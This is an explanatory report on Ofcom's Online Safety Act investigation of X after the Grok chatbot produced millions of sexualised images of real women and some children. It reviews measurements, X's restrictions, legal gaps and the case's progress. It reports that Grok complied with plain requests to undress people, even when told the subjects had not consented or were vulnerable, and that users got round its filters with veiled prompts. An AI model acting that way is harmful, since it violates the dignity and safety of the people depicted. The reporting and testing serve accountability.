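# Ofcom's Online Safety Act investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images

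## What Grok did on X, and how Ofcom became involved

On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's independent communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into the social media platform X. In the previous two weeks, people had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make and post very large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Ofcom was acting under the Online Safety Act (the Act), a 2023 law that requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom judges whether a service has taken adequate steps to protect people in the UK, and can fine one that has not. It does not order platforms to delete particular posts.

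Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and already owned X, formerly Twitter, when the images appeared. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns the company that provides X, which is a different company from xAI.

### Three ways to get an image

The most visible route is the Grok account on X. Users write to it in public, usually under somebody else's post, and the chatbot replies in the same thread. If a user asks it to "put her in a bikini" under a post with a photo, it replies with the altered photo, which anyone reading the thread can see. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts mentioning the account and found that 95% were replies, nearly all written by someone other than the original post's author.

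On 29 December 2025 X added an "Edit image" button, which let users alter a picture already on the platform with one click.

Standalone Grok is a separate website and app where users talk to the chatbot alone, and the results stay private unless they share them. It also allows the most explicit content. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the Grok website in August 2025 that generates adult content, including full nudity. The Grok account on X generally did not go that far.

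The extent of X's responsibility for Grok is also disputed outside the UK. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that under the EU's platform law, Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it. None of X's three annual risk reports under that law mentioned Grok, although AI Forensics found that X's risk reporting identified generative AI as a significant source of risk.

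### From the first reports to Ofcom's deadline

People were asking Grok to undress women well before that winter. In *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, Maiberg (2025) reported the practice for the news site 404 Media on 6 May 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, by Newcombe, credits the discovery to Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat. A user would reply "remove her clothes" under a woman's photo, and Grok would post an image of her in lingerie or a bikini, or occasionally a link to a separate chat containing the image. It refused to make anyone fully naked. After the 404 Media story, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So more than seven months before the surge, the problem was public and xAI evidently had some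 way to refuse these requests.

The refusals did not last. According to AI Forensics, bikini requests became more common and then escalated throughout December. On 28 December the Grok account posted an "apology" for generating sexualised images of two girls aged somewhere between 12 and 16. X launched the edit button the next day.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in interest to that day. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many. The button was only two days old when Musk posted, so these totals don't show how much of the increase came from his example and how much from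 the new feature.

One of those affected, a 23-year-old student whom Bloomberg called Maddie, found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her with her boyfriend in a bar. The first had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no response. Both images were still up a week later when Bloomberg published its article, which The Star also ran under the title *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

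French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that, around the same time, the Grok account promised urgent fixes to "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's posts, so neither this promise nor the December apology is good evidence of what the company had decided.

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain what it had done to comply with its duties to UK users. X answered in time and xAI replied the same day, according to Ofcom (2026), which announced the investigation the following Monday.

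### How many images

The numbers in circulation come from four outside measurements. Bouchaud made the earliest. Bloomberg published one by Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher. Conger and colleagues made another for the New York Times and reported it alongside an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

| Measurement | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
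| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 from the Grok account | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images; separately, 2% showed people who appeared 18 or younger |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Posts by the Grok account | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
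| CCDH, in Conger and colleagues | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children |

The 2% in Bouchaud's study, which is often misread, covers everyone a Google vision model judged to look 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked that subset by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. AI Forensics' later policy brief changed "18 or younger" to "under 18", though a footnote adds that the people were not necessarily in minimal attire. The sample ends on 1 January, just as the volume rose sharply, and Bouchaud disclaims any conclusion beyond the data collected.

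CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, about 0.5%, more than three times Bouchaud's share. The different dates and definitions could both explain the difference. CCDH then scaled its sample up to an estimated 4.6 million images in all, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains. That gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Each image in the sample represents about 230, so each misjudged age changes the estimate by about 230. Even if CCDH judged every image correctly, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which treats the estimate as a minimum and uses a legal category in place of the researchers' own.

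CCDH's figure of three million depends mostly on what it counted as sexualised. It included images of people in swimwear, so an adult who asked to see themselves in a bikini would count. AFP pointed out, in a story on SpaceDaily, that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the consent of the person pictured. The New York Times figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children, and partly because the newspaper meant it to be conservative. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

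Oh's count is the hardest to interpret. Bloomberg gave no criteria for "sexually suggestive" and did not explain how Oh had collected the posts. It compared the 6,700 with an average of 79 new images an hour at five other leading sites, but did not make clear whether that average was for each site or all five together. The count is also hard to reconcile with CCDH's figure of three million images over eleven days, which works out at about 11,400 an hour, well above what Oh counted in the middle of the surge. Oh may have captured only part of the account's output.

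For these reasons, the figures can't meaningfully be added together or read as a trend. Still, a large part of what Grok posted in those days seems to have been sexualised, since the lowest share anyone reported was 41%, for women alone. None of the four measured how many images were illegal in the UK, which is harder to determine and is what matters to Ofcom.

### What X changed, and whether it worked

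X first limited Grok on 9 January (8 January in the US), when it restricted image generation by the Grok account to paid subscribers. The "Edit image" button and standalone Grok stayed open to everyone. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

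On 14 January X said it had put technical measures in place to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that these applied to paying subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, without naming the places. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" and continued its investigation. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the platform, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

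Musk blamed users from the start. On 3 January he wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. As pressure from the British government grew, he said that the UK wanted "any excuse for censorship", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

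On 14 January Musk also claimed to know of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. His claim covered only naked images, while the counts on X also included images of people in underwear or swimwear. The claim is also hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' findings on standalone Grok. Its researchers analysed about 2,000 conversations there, most of them containing nudity or sexual activity, and flagged to French regulators images of people they suspected were minors.

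xAI took the argument about users to court in July 2026, when it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly making CSAM with Grok. As Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, reported, the company called the chatbot a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and put the arrests it had helped bring about at 244 or more. Punishing users does answer part of the complaint. It does not explain why Grok complied in the first place. AI Forensics stressed that nobody had needed to trick the system, since plain requests were enough.

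Outside tests of the limits had mixed results, but the Grok account clearly improved. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of that drop must have come before X announced its ban, so either X had tightened the filters earlier or the paywall had changed who was making requests. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

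Grok still made such pictures elsewhere. Reuters published the most detailed test on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and UK gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, made up stories in which the subject had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A second round on 27 and 28 January produced 29 sexualised images from 43 requests.

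Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok, and with numbers this small it could well be chance. Of the 24 requests that failed across both rounds, only seven drew a message calling the request inappropriate. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or near-identical prompts every time. The test shows that Grok's refusals were weak, but it gives little evidence about the most serious material because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They also agreed that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images. xAI responded to their questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

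By 19 March xAI had put standalone Grok's image tool behind a subscription as well. In June the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and a US congresswoman accessible on the Grok website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) describes the usual method, in which users replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions of the scene. Some of this material had spread to X, which removed some posts after Wired asked about them. In preliminary findings that month, Canada's privacy commissioner saw no evidence yet that the new restrictions were effective.

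In November the states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. This time X replied with a long public statement about protecting children. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) took the statement as a marked change of tone. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the best measurements of the Grok account itself still date from January.

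## What the Act requires of X, and which uses of Grok it misses

Ofcom opened its case under sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the Act, all of which applied to X well before the surge. According to Ofcom, the duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, and the duty to act on that risk took effect a day later. The matching duties to protect children followed in late July. X had therefore been under the illegal-content duties for seven weeks when 404 Media published its story in May 2025.

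### What X has to do

Section 9 requires X to assess how people in the UK could come across illegal content on the platform, and how others could use the platform to commit certain crimes. X must keep this assessment up to date, and must assess the effects of any significant change to the service before making it. The "Edit image" button looks like such a change. If X didn't assess the button, or overlooked its use to undress people in images, Ofcom could find a breach without first settling how many of the resulting images were illegal, so this may be the simplest part of the case to prove.

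Section 10 sets out what X must do about the risk. Its strictest duties cover "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and intimate image abuse, meaning sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without their consent. AI-made images count. X must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering this material and to reduce the risk that people use the platform to commit the related offences. It must also have systems that minimise how long the material stays up and remove it swiftly once X knows about it.

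The Act does not specify which measures are proportionate for an image generator. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures, but a company can choose others if they also meet its duties. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), expects Ofcom to look for limits on prompts and outputs, restrictions on altering pictures of real people, and testing before launch. X announced limits of roughly this kind on 14 January, and the firm thinks the case will focus on why they weren't there from the start. X introduced them about two weeks into the surge, which makes it harder to argue that they were impractical in December.

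Ofcom is judging X's systems, so these duties don't make X liable for each illegal post. A platform with good systems can host an illegal image for a while without breaking the Act, and X could break the Act even if it removed every image anyone reported. Maddie's unanswered reports therefore don't establish a breach on their own, but a pattern of such cases would be evidence about X's systems.

Her experience is also relevant to sections 20 and 21, under which X must let people report illegal content easily, run a complaints procedure and take appropriate action on the complaints it receives. But section 22 requires X to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy when it chooses its safety measures, so a rule that removed every picture of a woman in swimwear might be hard to defend.

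Sections 11 and 12 protect children as viewers. X must assess what harmful content children could see and use "highly effective" age assurance (checks that establish whether a user is an adult) to stop them seeing pornography. Ofcom has since set these duties aside in the X case, without making findings.

### Where chatbots fit

The Act regulates three kinds of service: user-to-user services, where users can encounter content that other users create, upload or share; search services; and services that publish pornography. It has no separate category for AI. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs in July 2026 that chatbots "were not really around" when the debate about the Act began (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

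Ofcom explained on 3 February 2026 that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

The Act applies most clearly to the Grok account. X is a user-to-user service, and adding a chatbot does not change that. Simmons & Simmons point out that AI-made content shared on such a service counts as user-generated. The Act treats what a user makes with an automated tool as that user's own content, so the person who tells Grok to alter a photo is responsible for the result even though the post appears under Grok's name. A bot can also count as a user, but only if the service's provider does not control it. Because X and xAI are under common ownership, treating Grok as a user would be a weaker basis for the case.

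If a user creates an image with standalone Grok and nobody else can see it there, the image is not user-generated content under the Act. It is not search content either, unless the chatbot searched the internet to produce it. Searching the web to answer other questions does not make the image search content. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok "in this case".

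This reasoning seems right for private images, but it may not cover everything on the Grok website. The Act does cover images that users of a chatbot can share with other users. The Grok website seems to have allowed such sharing, judging by the chat links from 2025 and the deepfakes that Wired found. Ofcom's February statement did not discuss these sharing features, which could bring shared images under the Act.

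The Act can also cover a chatbot through its rules on pornography. A service that publishes pornography must use highly effective age checks, and Ofcom applies this rule to pornography that a chatbot generates. The rule plainly matters to xAI because of "Spicy Mode". In February Ofcom was not investigating xAI, but it was demanding answers from the company about the risks of standalone Grok and considering whether to investigate its age checks.

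### One image in four situations

Suppose a man uses Grok to turn an ordinary photo of a woman he knows into a picture of her in her underwear, without her consent. Who has to act depends heavily on where he does this.

| What happens | Duty under the Act | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) The Grok account posts the image on X | X must have assessed and reduced the risk, and must remove the image swiftly once it knows | Ofcom against X; police against the man |
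| (b) He makes it in standalone Grok and never shares it | None, for X or xAI | Police against the man, if he made it on or after 6 February 2026 |
| (c) He makes it in standalone Grok, then uploads it to X | X has the same duties as for any other upload; xAI has none | Ofcom against X; police against the man |
| (d) Standalone Grok makes a pornographic version and has no effective age check | xAI must keep children from seeing pornography | Ofcom against xAI, over the age check only; police against the man, as in (b) |

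If someone makes the image outside X and then uploads it, X cannot refuse the prompt and has to recognise the finished picture, which is harder. The Act does not require the company whose tool made the picture to stop it.

The age check protects children who might see the picture, but it does not protect the woman in it. xAI could comply fully and still make the picture for any adult who asked. An investigation of xAI on this ground would be worthwhile, but it would not address the complaint that started the affair.

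The example uses underwear because Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, said in January that the sharing offence covers images of people in their underwear. She did not say the same of swimwear, although many of Grok's users asked for bikinis. How much of the January material was illegal may depend partly on the distinction between underwear and swimwear. The law was already stricter for images of children, since possessing an intimate or sexual image of a child is a crime whether or not the image is artificial.

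The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, may also have a role in all four situations. It opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the ICO is looking at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A recognisable photo of someone is personal data even if no other user sees the image Grok makes from it, so the ICO can investigate private images that Ofcom cannot.

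By July the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, had resigned, and Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she was recruiting a new chair for the ICO and ordering a review of its culture and governance. It's unclear whether this has slowed the ICO's Grok investigation.

### What has changed in the law

Until February 2026 the man in the example committed no intimate-image offence by making the picture and keeping it to himself. Parliament had created an offence covering this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes that critics had accused them of delaying. On 12 January Kendall told MPs the offence would take effect that week, but it did not do so until 6 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data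 (Use and Access) Act*. Since then it has been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one.

The offence came too late to cover the images that prompted the investigation. It also applies to individuals, so it is useful only if the police can identify them. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in October that anonymity, access to platform data and international borders were hindering investigations involving Grok images.

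The ban on nudification tools, in force since 29 June 2026, targets suppliers. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer "a thing", including an online service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the supplier was doing this. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to or connive in a company's offence are also guilty.

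The final text could cover Grok. It is looser than Kendall's description of the plan as a ban on tools "designed to create" such images, which suggests single-purpose apps. It gives a defence to suppliers who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. That defence would be of little use to an app that exists to undress people, but it makes much more sense for a general image tool with filters. On that reading, a prosecutor could ask whether xAI's safeguards after 29 June were good enough.

 

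The offence applies only in England and Wales, except that UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law can also commit it abroad. xAI is American, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that it supplied the tool in England or Wales. Police received guidance on the offence only in mid-October, when the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

The same law requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report and stop people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) adds that individuals can face criminal liability if they fail to comply. For someone in Maddie's position, the 48-hour limit would be a real improvement on "swiftly", which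 sets no specific deadline. It is unclear whether the limit already applies. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists "online take-down processes" among the parts that have started, which suggests that it does but doesn't confirm it.

Ofcom has also been tightening its demands. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had "weeks left" to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. That deadline has presumably passed.

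### What is still only promised

The gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots remains open in December 2026. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations, but it places no duty on any chatbot provider until they do. No draft regulations appear to have reached Parliament. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December unless they lay a draft first.

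The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service, and regulations could apply to companies based abroad. Ministers could give xAI the duties X already has under sections 9 and 10, and its duties on reporting and complaints, and let Ofcom fine the company for breaches. They could also exempt whole kinds of AI service, so the effect on standalone Grok will depend on how the regulations are drafted.

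Kendall also promised in January to make creating and requesting intimate images priority offences under the Online Safety Act. In February, two ministers still described this as an intention (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The change would require X to reduce the risk of people using the Grok account to make such images, as well as the risk of the images spreading. It would not cover standalone Grok unless ministers also brought that within the Act.

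A separate offence of making or supplying tools for generating child sexual abuse images was still not in force in August. It carries a maximum of five years in prison. The ban on nudification tools does not fill this gap, because its definition comes from the offence about images of adults.

New codes of practice are further along. Murray laid a set before Parliament on 16 November (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). They recommend using technology to detect previously unknown CSAM and banning users who generate, share or upload child abuse content. The inclusion of "generate" matters for X because users can make images there by asking for them. Parliament has a period in which to reject the codes, so they were probably not yet in force at the start of December.

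In September the government promised another law, which would require major technology companies to build protections for children into devices. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), Lisa Nandy, by then the minister responsible for online safety, said that apps used by children would also have to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. Neither measure would help an adult whose photo someone had altered.

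### The case for checks before release

Forty-eight MPs who wrote to Kendall on 3 February thought most of these remedies come too late. In their letter, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), they call Ofcom's intervention "swift, but reactive". The surge had moved faster than any investigation could. The MPs also complained that nobody knew whether the government's AI Security Institute had assessed Grok for these risks before launch. They wanted an AI-specific law requiring safety testing and risk assessment before release.

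The MPs' argument is weakened by the fact that X already had to assess significant changes before making them. If X failed to do so, as the MPs suspected, the problem was at least partly non-compliance with an existing rule. But the MPs were right that the rule leaves two gaps. X carries out the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result before launch. The rule also does not bind xAI as the developer of standalone Grok.

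The government does not seem to have published a direct reply. The new power over AI services is a partial answer, since ministers could use it to make xAI assess its own changes in advance. In July Kendall admitted to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the eight years spent on the Online Safety Act were "just not good enough". She said she was open to ways of updating the law faster, but did not commit to testing before release.

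A proposal from October comes closer to what the MPs wanted. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, describes a clause that the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. It is not yet law, and because the bill is about cyber security, it's unclear whether ministers could use the clause to test for sexualised images.

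## How the investigation has run and what it has found

Ofcom's case is based on duties that already applied to X in January, regardless of what Parliament adds to the law. By early December 2026 the investigation was almost eleven months old and Ofcom was still gathering evidence. It had neither accused X of a breach nor cleared it. The only problem it had publicly described was a flaw in X's age checks that had little to do with Grok.

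### The steps, and where the case stands

Ofcom outlined the procedure when it opened the case. The Act requires Ofcom to follow the main steps, so it cannot skip to a decision however strong the evidence looks.

| Step | What happens | In the X case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial assessment | Ofcom looks at the available evidence and decides whether to investigate | 5 to 12 January |
| Opening | Ofcom announces which company and which duties it is examining | 12 January |
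| Information requests | The company must answer Ofcom's questions by law | First requests in the week after opening, more since |
| Analysis | Ofcom examines whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the company broke its duties | Under way; Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October |
| Provisional notice of contravention | Ofcom tells the company what it thinks went wrong and on what evidence | Not yet |
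| Reply | The company responds to the provisional findings in full | Not yet |
| Final decision | Ofcom decides whether the company broke the law | Not yet |

The first step, which Ofcom called an "expedited assessment", took only a week. Ofcom can't have had much evidence beyond press reports, X's answer of 9 January and what its own staff could see on the platform.

The next thing to watch for is a provisional notice, a reasoned accusation that X could still persuade Ofcom to change in its reply. Ofcom can issue one only if the evidence gives it reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties. It may not have done so yet because it is building a careful case, or because the evidence is weaker than the reports in January suggested. Ofcom has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

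In October Ofcom said it was still collecting evidence and aimed to publish another update "later this year". At the start of December the case page was still dated October, and no further update seems to have appeared elsewhere.

### How Ofcom gathered its evidence

Most of the evidence has probably come from X. Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests in the week after it opened the case, and was still sending more in February. X has to answer accurately, completely and on time, and risks a fine if it doesn't.

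Ofcom hasn't published its questions, but X's risk assessments must have been one of the main subjects. Services have to write these assessments but only have to send them to Ofcom if it formally asks, according to its reply to a member of the public, *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom may therefore not have read X's assessment of Grok before the surge. A dated document showing that X had considered the "Edit image" button before launch would help the company a good deal, but outsiders can't check whether one exists.

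The day after the case opened, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) wrote in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* that its progress would be hard to predict, partly because the Act relies heavily on risk assessments and there is little transparency about what happens to them. They also thought Ofcom's earlier hints about the state of platforms' assessments were a bad sign for a quick process.

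On 17 February, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The details are in Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as its research plans change. During February and March, Ofcom's researchers used Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to access X and Grok on X, and recorded how the services worked. They tried to minimise contact with other users. Ofcom has not said what the researchers asked Grok to do, and it has published no results.

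X had restricted the Grok account in January, before the audit, so the researchers were testing a different product from the one that flooded the platform with sexualised images at New Year. Ofcom is asking both whether X *has failed* and whether it *is failing* to meet its duties, and the audit is much better evidence on the second question. A finding that Grok was still undressing people in March would undercut X's claim to have fixed the problem, but a finding that it had stopped would be very little evidence about December.

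The researchers were probably also limited in what they could prompt. Because requesting intimate images is now an offence, they would presumably have needed willing subjects, as the Reuters reporters had. They are also very unlikely to have asked for sexualised images of children. So for the most serious material, X's own records are likely to be better evidence than anything the audit produced.

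Another possible weakness is that X could have recognised the accounts. Ofcom planned to use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary in a separate project, begun in the summer, on how a few unnamed platforms handle illegal content. It gave no such assurance about the X audit, which it had also announced publicly. There is no sign that X treated the researchers differently, but it could have done so if it knew which accounts to look for.

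### Why so little is public

Early on, one person requested X's answer to Ofcom's first letter. Another requested records of that first contact and asked whether X had submitted its risk assessment. Ofcom replied to the second request on 4 February, confirming that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI, and no penalty to X over a risk assessment. It withheld everything else, including whether X had submitted the assessment.

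Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from disclosing information about a particular business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or another legal exception applies. Freedom of information law normally requires a public body to weigh secrecy against the public interest, but this exemption is absolute, so Ofcom does not. Ofcom gave the same reason on 27 January for withholding X's answer. X could consent to the release of its letter, but evidently had not done so.

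Ofcom refused a third request, for all records on Grok and X since 1 December 2025, on cost grounds. It estimated that about 20 staff in seven areas of its work would each need at least an hour just to find the material, and the legal limit is 18 hours in total. It suggested asking for something narrower, such as minutes of its meetings with the companies, but warned that other exemptions might then apply.

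Some of the silence is Ofcom's choice. In February it said that a "running commentary" on a live investigation would be inappropriate, which is a normal position for an enforcement agency. Section 393 protects information about businesses, but it doesn't obviously prevent Ofcom from publishing a timetable for its own work. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, seemed to recognise the problem in January, when she told a parliamentary committee that Ofcom was giving "deep thought" to how it could say more about its dealings with big companies (Hersey, 2026, *UK's Ofcom wants to go public on progress with supervised big companies*).

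### What Ofcom announced in October

Ofcom made its first substantive statement about its evidence on 14 October. X puts pornographic posts behind an age gate, which is meant to open only for users who have shown they are adults. Ofcom found that users who had not done so could still see the posts "in certain circumstances", which it didn't describe. When Ofcom raised the problem, X immediately changed the system so that the gate stays shut for everyone who hasn't completed one of X's age checks.

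Ofcom then dropped a large part of the case, at least for now. It is no longer investigating whether X met its duties to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content, or the related duties on reports and complaints. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including how X handles reports of it. Ofcom said narrowing the case would let it proceed "in a timely and efficient way".

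Ofcom is still investigating the part of the original complaint about sexualised images of children, because those images come under the illegal-content duties. The part it set aside concerns children viewing pornography.

Ofcom also made no findings on the duties it set aside, so it has neither cleared X on child protection nor found a breach. It said it might return to those duties if new information came to light. Ofcom identified only a "concern", which X dealt with, and has not said how long the flaw existed, whether any children got through, or whether it tested X's repair. The duty to keep children away from pornography had applied since July 2025, so X may have been in breach for some time without any formal consequence.

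The trade-off looks defensible because the flaw was apparently narrow, X fixed it, and proving a past breach would have taken staff away from the complaint that started the case. But other companies may conclude that they can wait for Ofcom to find a fault and then repair it without penalty. X might like the same treatment for Grok, since it restricted the chatbot within days of Ofcom's first letter, but Ofcom hasn't offered this so far.

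The October announcement contained almost nothing about Grok itself. Ofcom said the age-gate problem was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. After nine months, Ofcom had still not publicly indicated what it thought about the edit button, the missing safeguards or how quickly X took images down.

### Hate content and the data-demand ruling

Two other disputes between Ofcom and X often turn up in the same news stories, and neither is part of this case.

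The first is about hate and terror content. On 15 May Ofcom accepted commitments from X on how the company would review such material when UK users report it. Digital Policy Alert lists them on the same timeline as the Grok investigation, and Ofcom announced X's first quarterly progress report together with the October news on Grok. Understandably, some coverage mixes the two matters. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), for example, puts a story about hate and terror content under a line about Grok deepfakes.

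According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X's report showed that it was reviewing this content faster, but Ofcom still doubted how effectively X took down illegal material. Those doubts may be relevant to the Grok case, where X's handling of reports is also an issue. But Ofcom would have to establish separately how X handled reports of altered photographs, because a slow response to a terrorist post is not evidence of that.

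The second dispute went to the High Court. In February Ofcom demanded detailed moderation figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies asked the court to strike down the demands as "extremely onerous" (Law360, *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*). X said no regulator had ever sent it a more burdensome request and that answering would cost millions of pounds. On 30 October the court ruled against all three companies, rejecting their argument that the demands were disproportionate (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand data under the Act (Hudson, *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, 2026).

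The ruling doesn't appear to decide anything in the Grok case. Ofcom sent these demands to three companies, two of which have no connection to Grok. It sent X its first requests in the Grok investigation in January. There is no indication that the court challenge delayed the investigation.

The court's decision to uphold a much broader demand helps Ofcom indirectly. If X objects that a question about Grok is too burdensome, it will now have to explain why the court should treat that question more strictly than the broader demand. The figures might also be useful if they show how quickly X removes intimate images, but it's unclear whether they are that detailed or whether Ofcom intends to use them in this case.

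### The dispute over speed

Politicians wanted a quick result from the start. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026), Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the content on X was "vile" and illegal. She pressed Ofcom to move fast but could not order it to. When an MP asked in April what the government had discussed with Ofcom about action against X, the minister Kanishka Narayan answered that enforcement decisions were "a matter for Ofcom alone", according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

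The 48 MPs complained in February that Ofcom was reacting after the harm. In September the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ofcom executives about the Act as a whole. Its notice for the session, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), mentions criticism of Ofcom as "slow" as well as "reactive".

Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's enforcement director, said in January that the case had the highest priority but that investigations had to be "legally robust and fairly decided". In February Ofcom said that such cases typically take months, and again that the process had to be fair if its decisions were to "stick".

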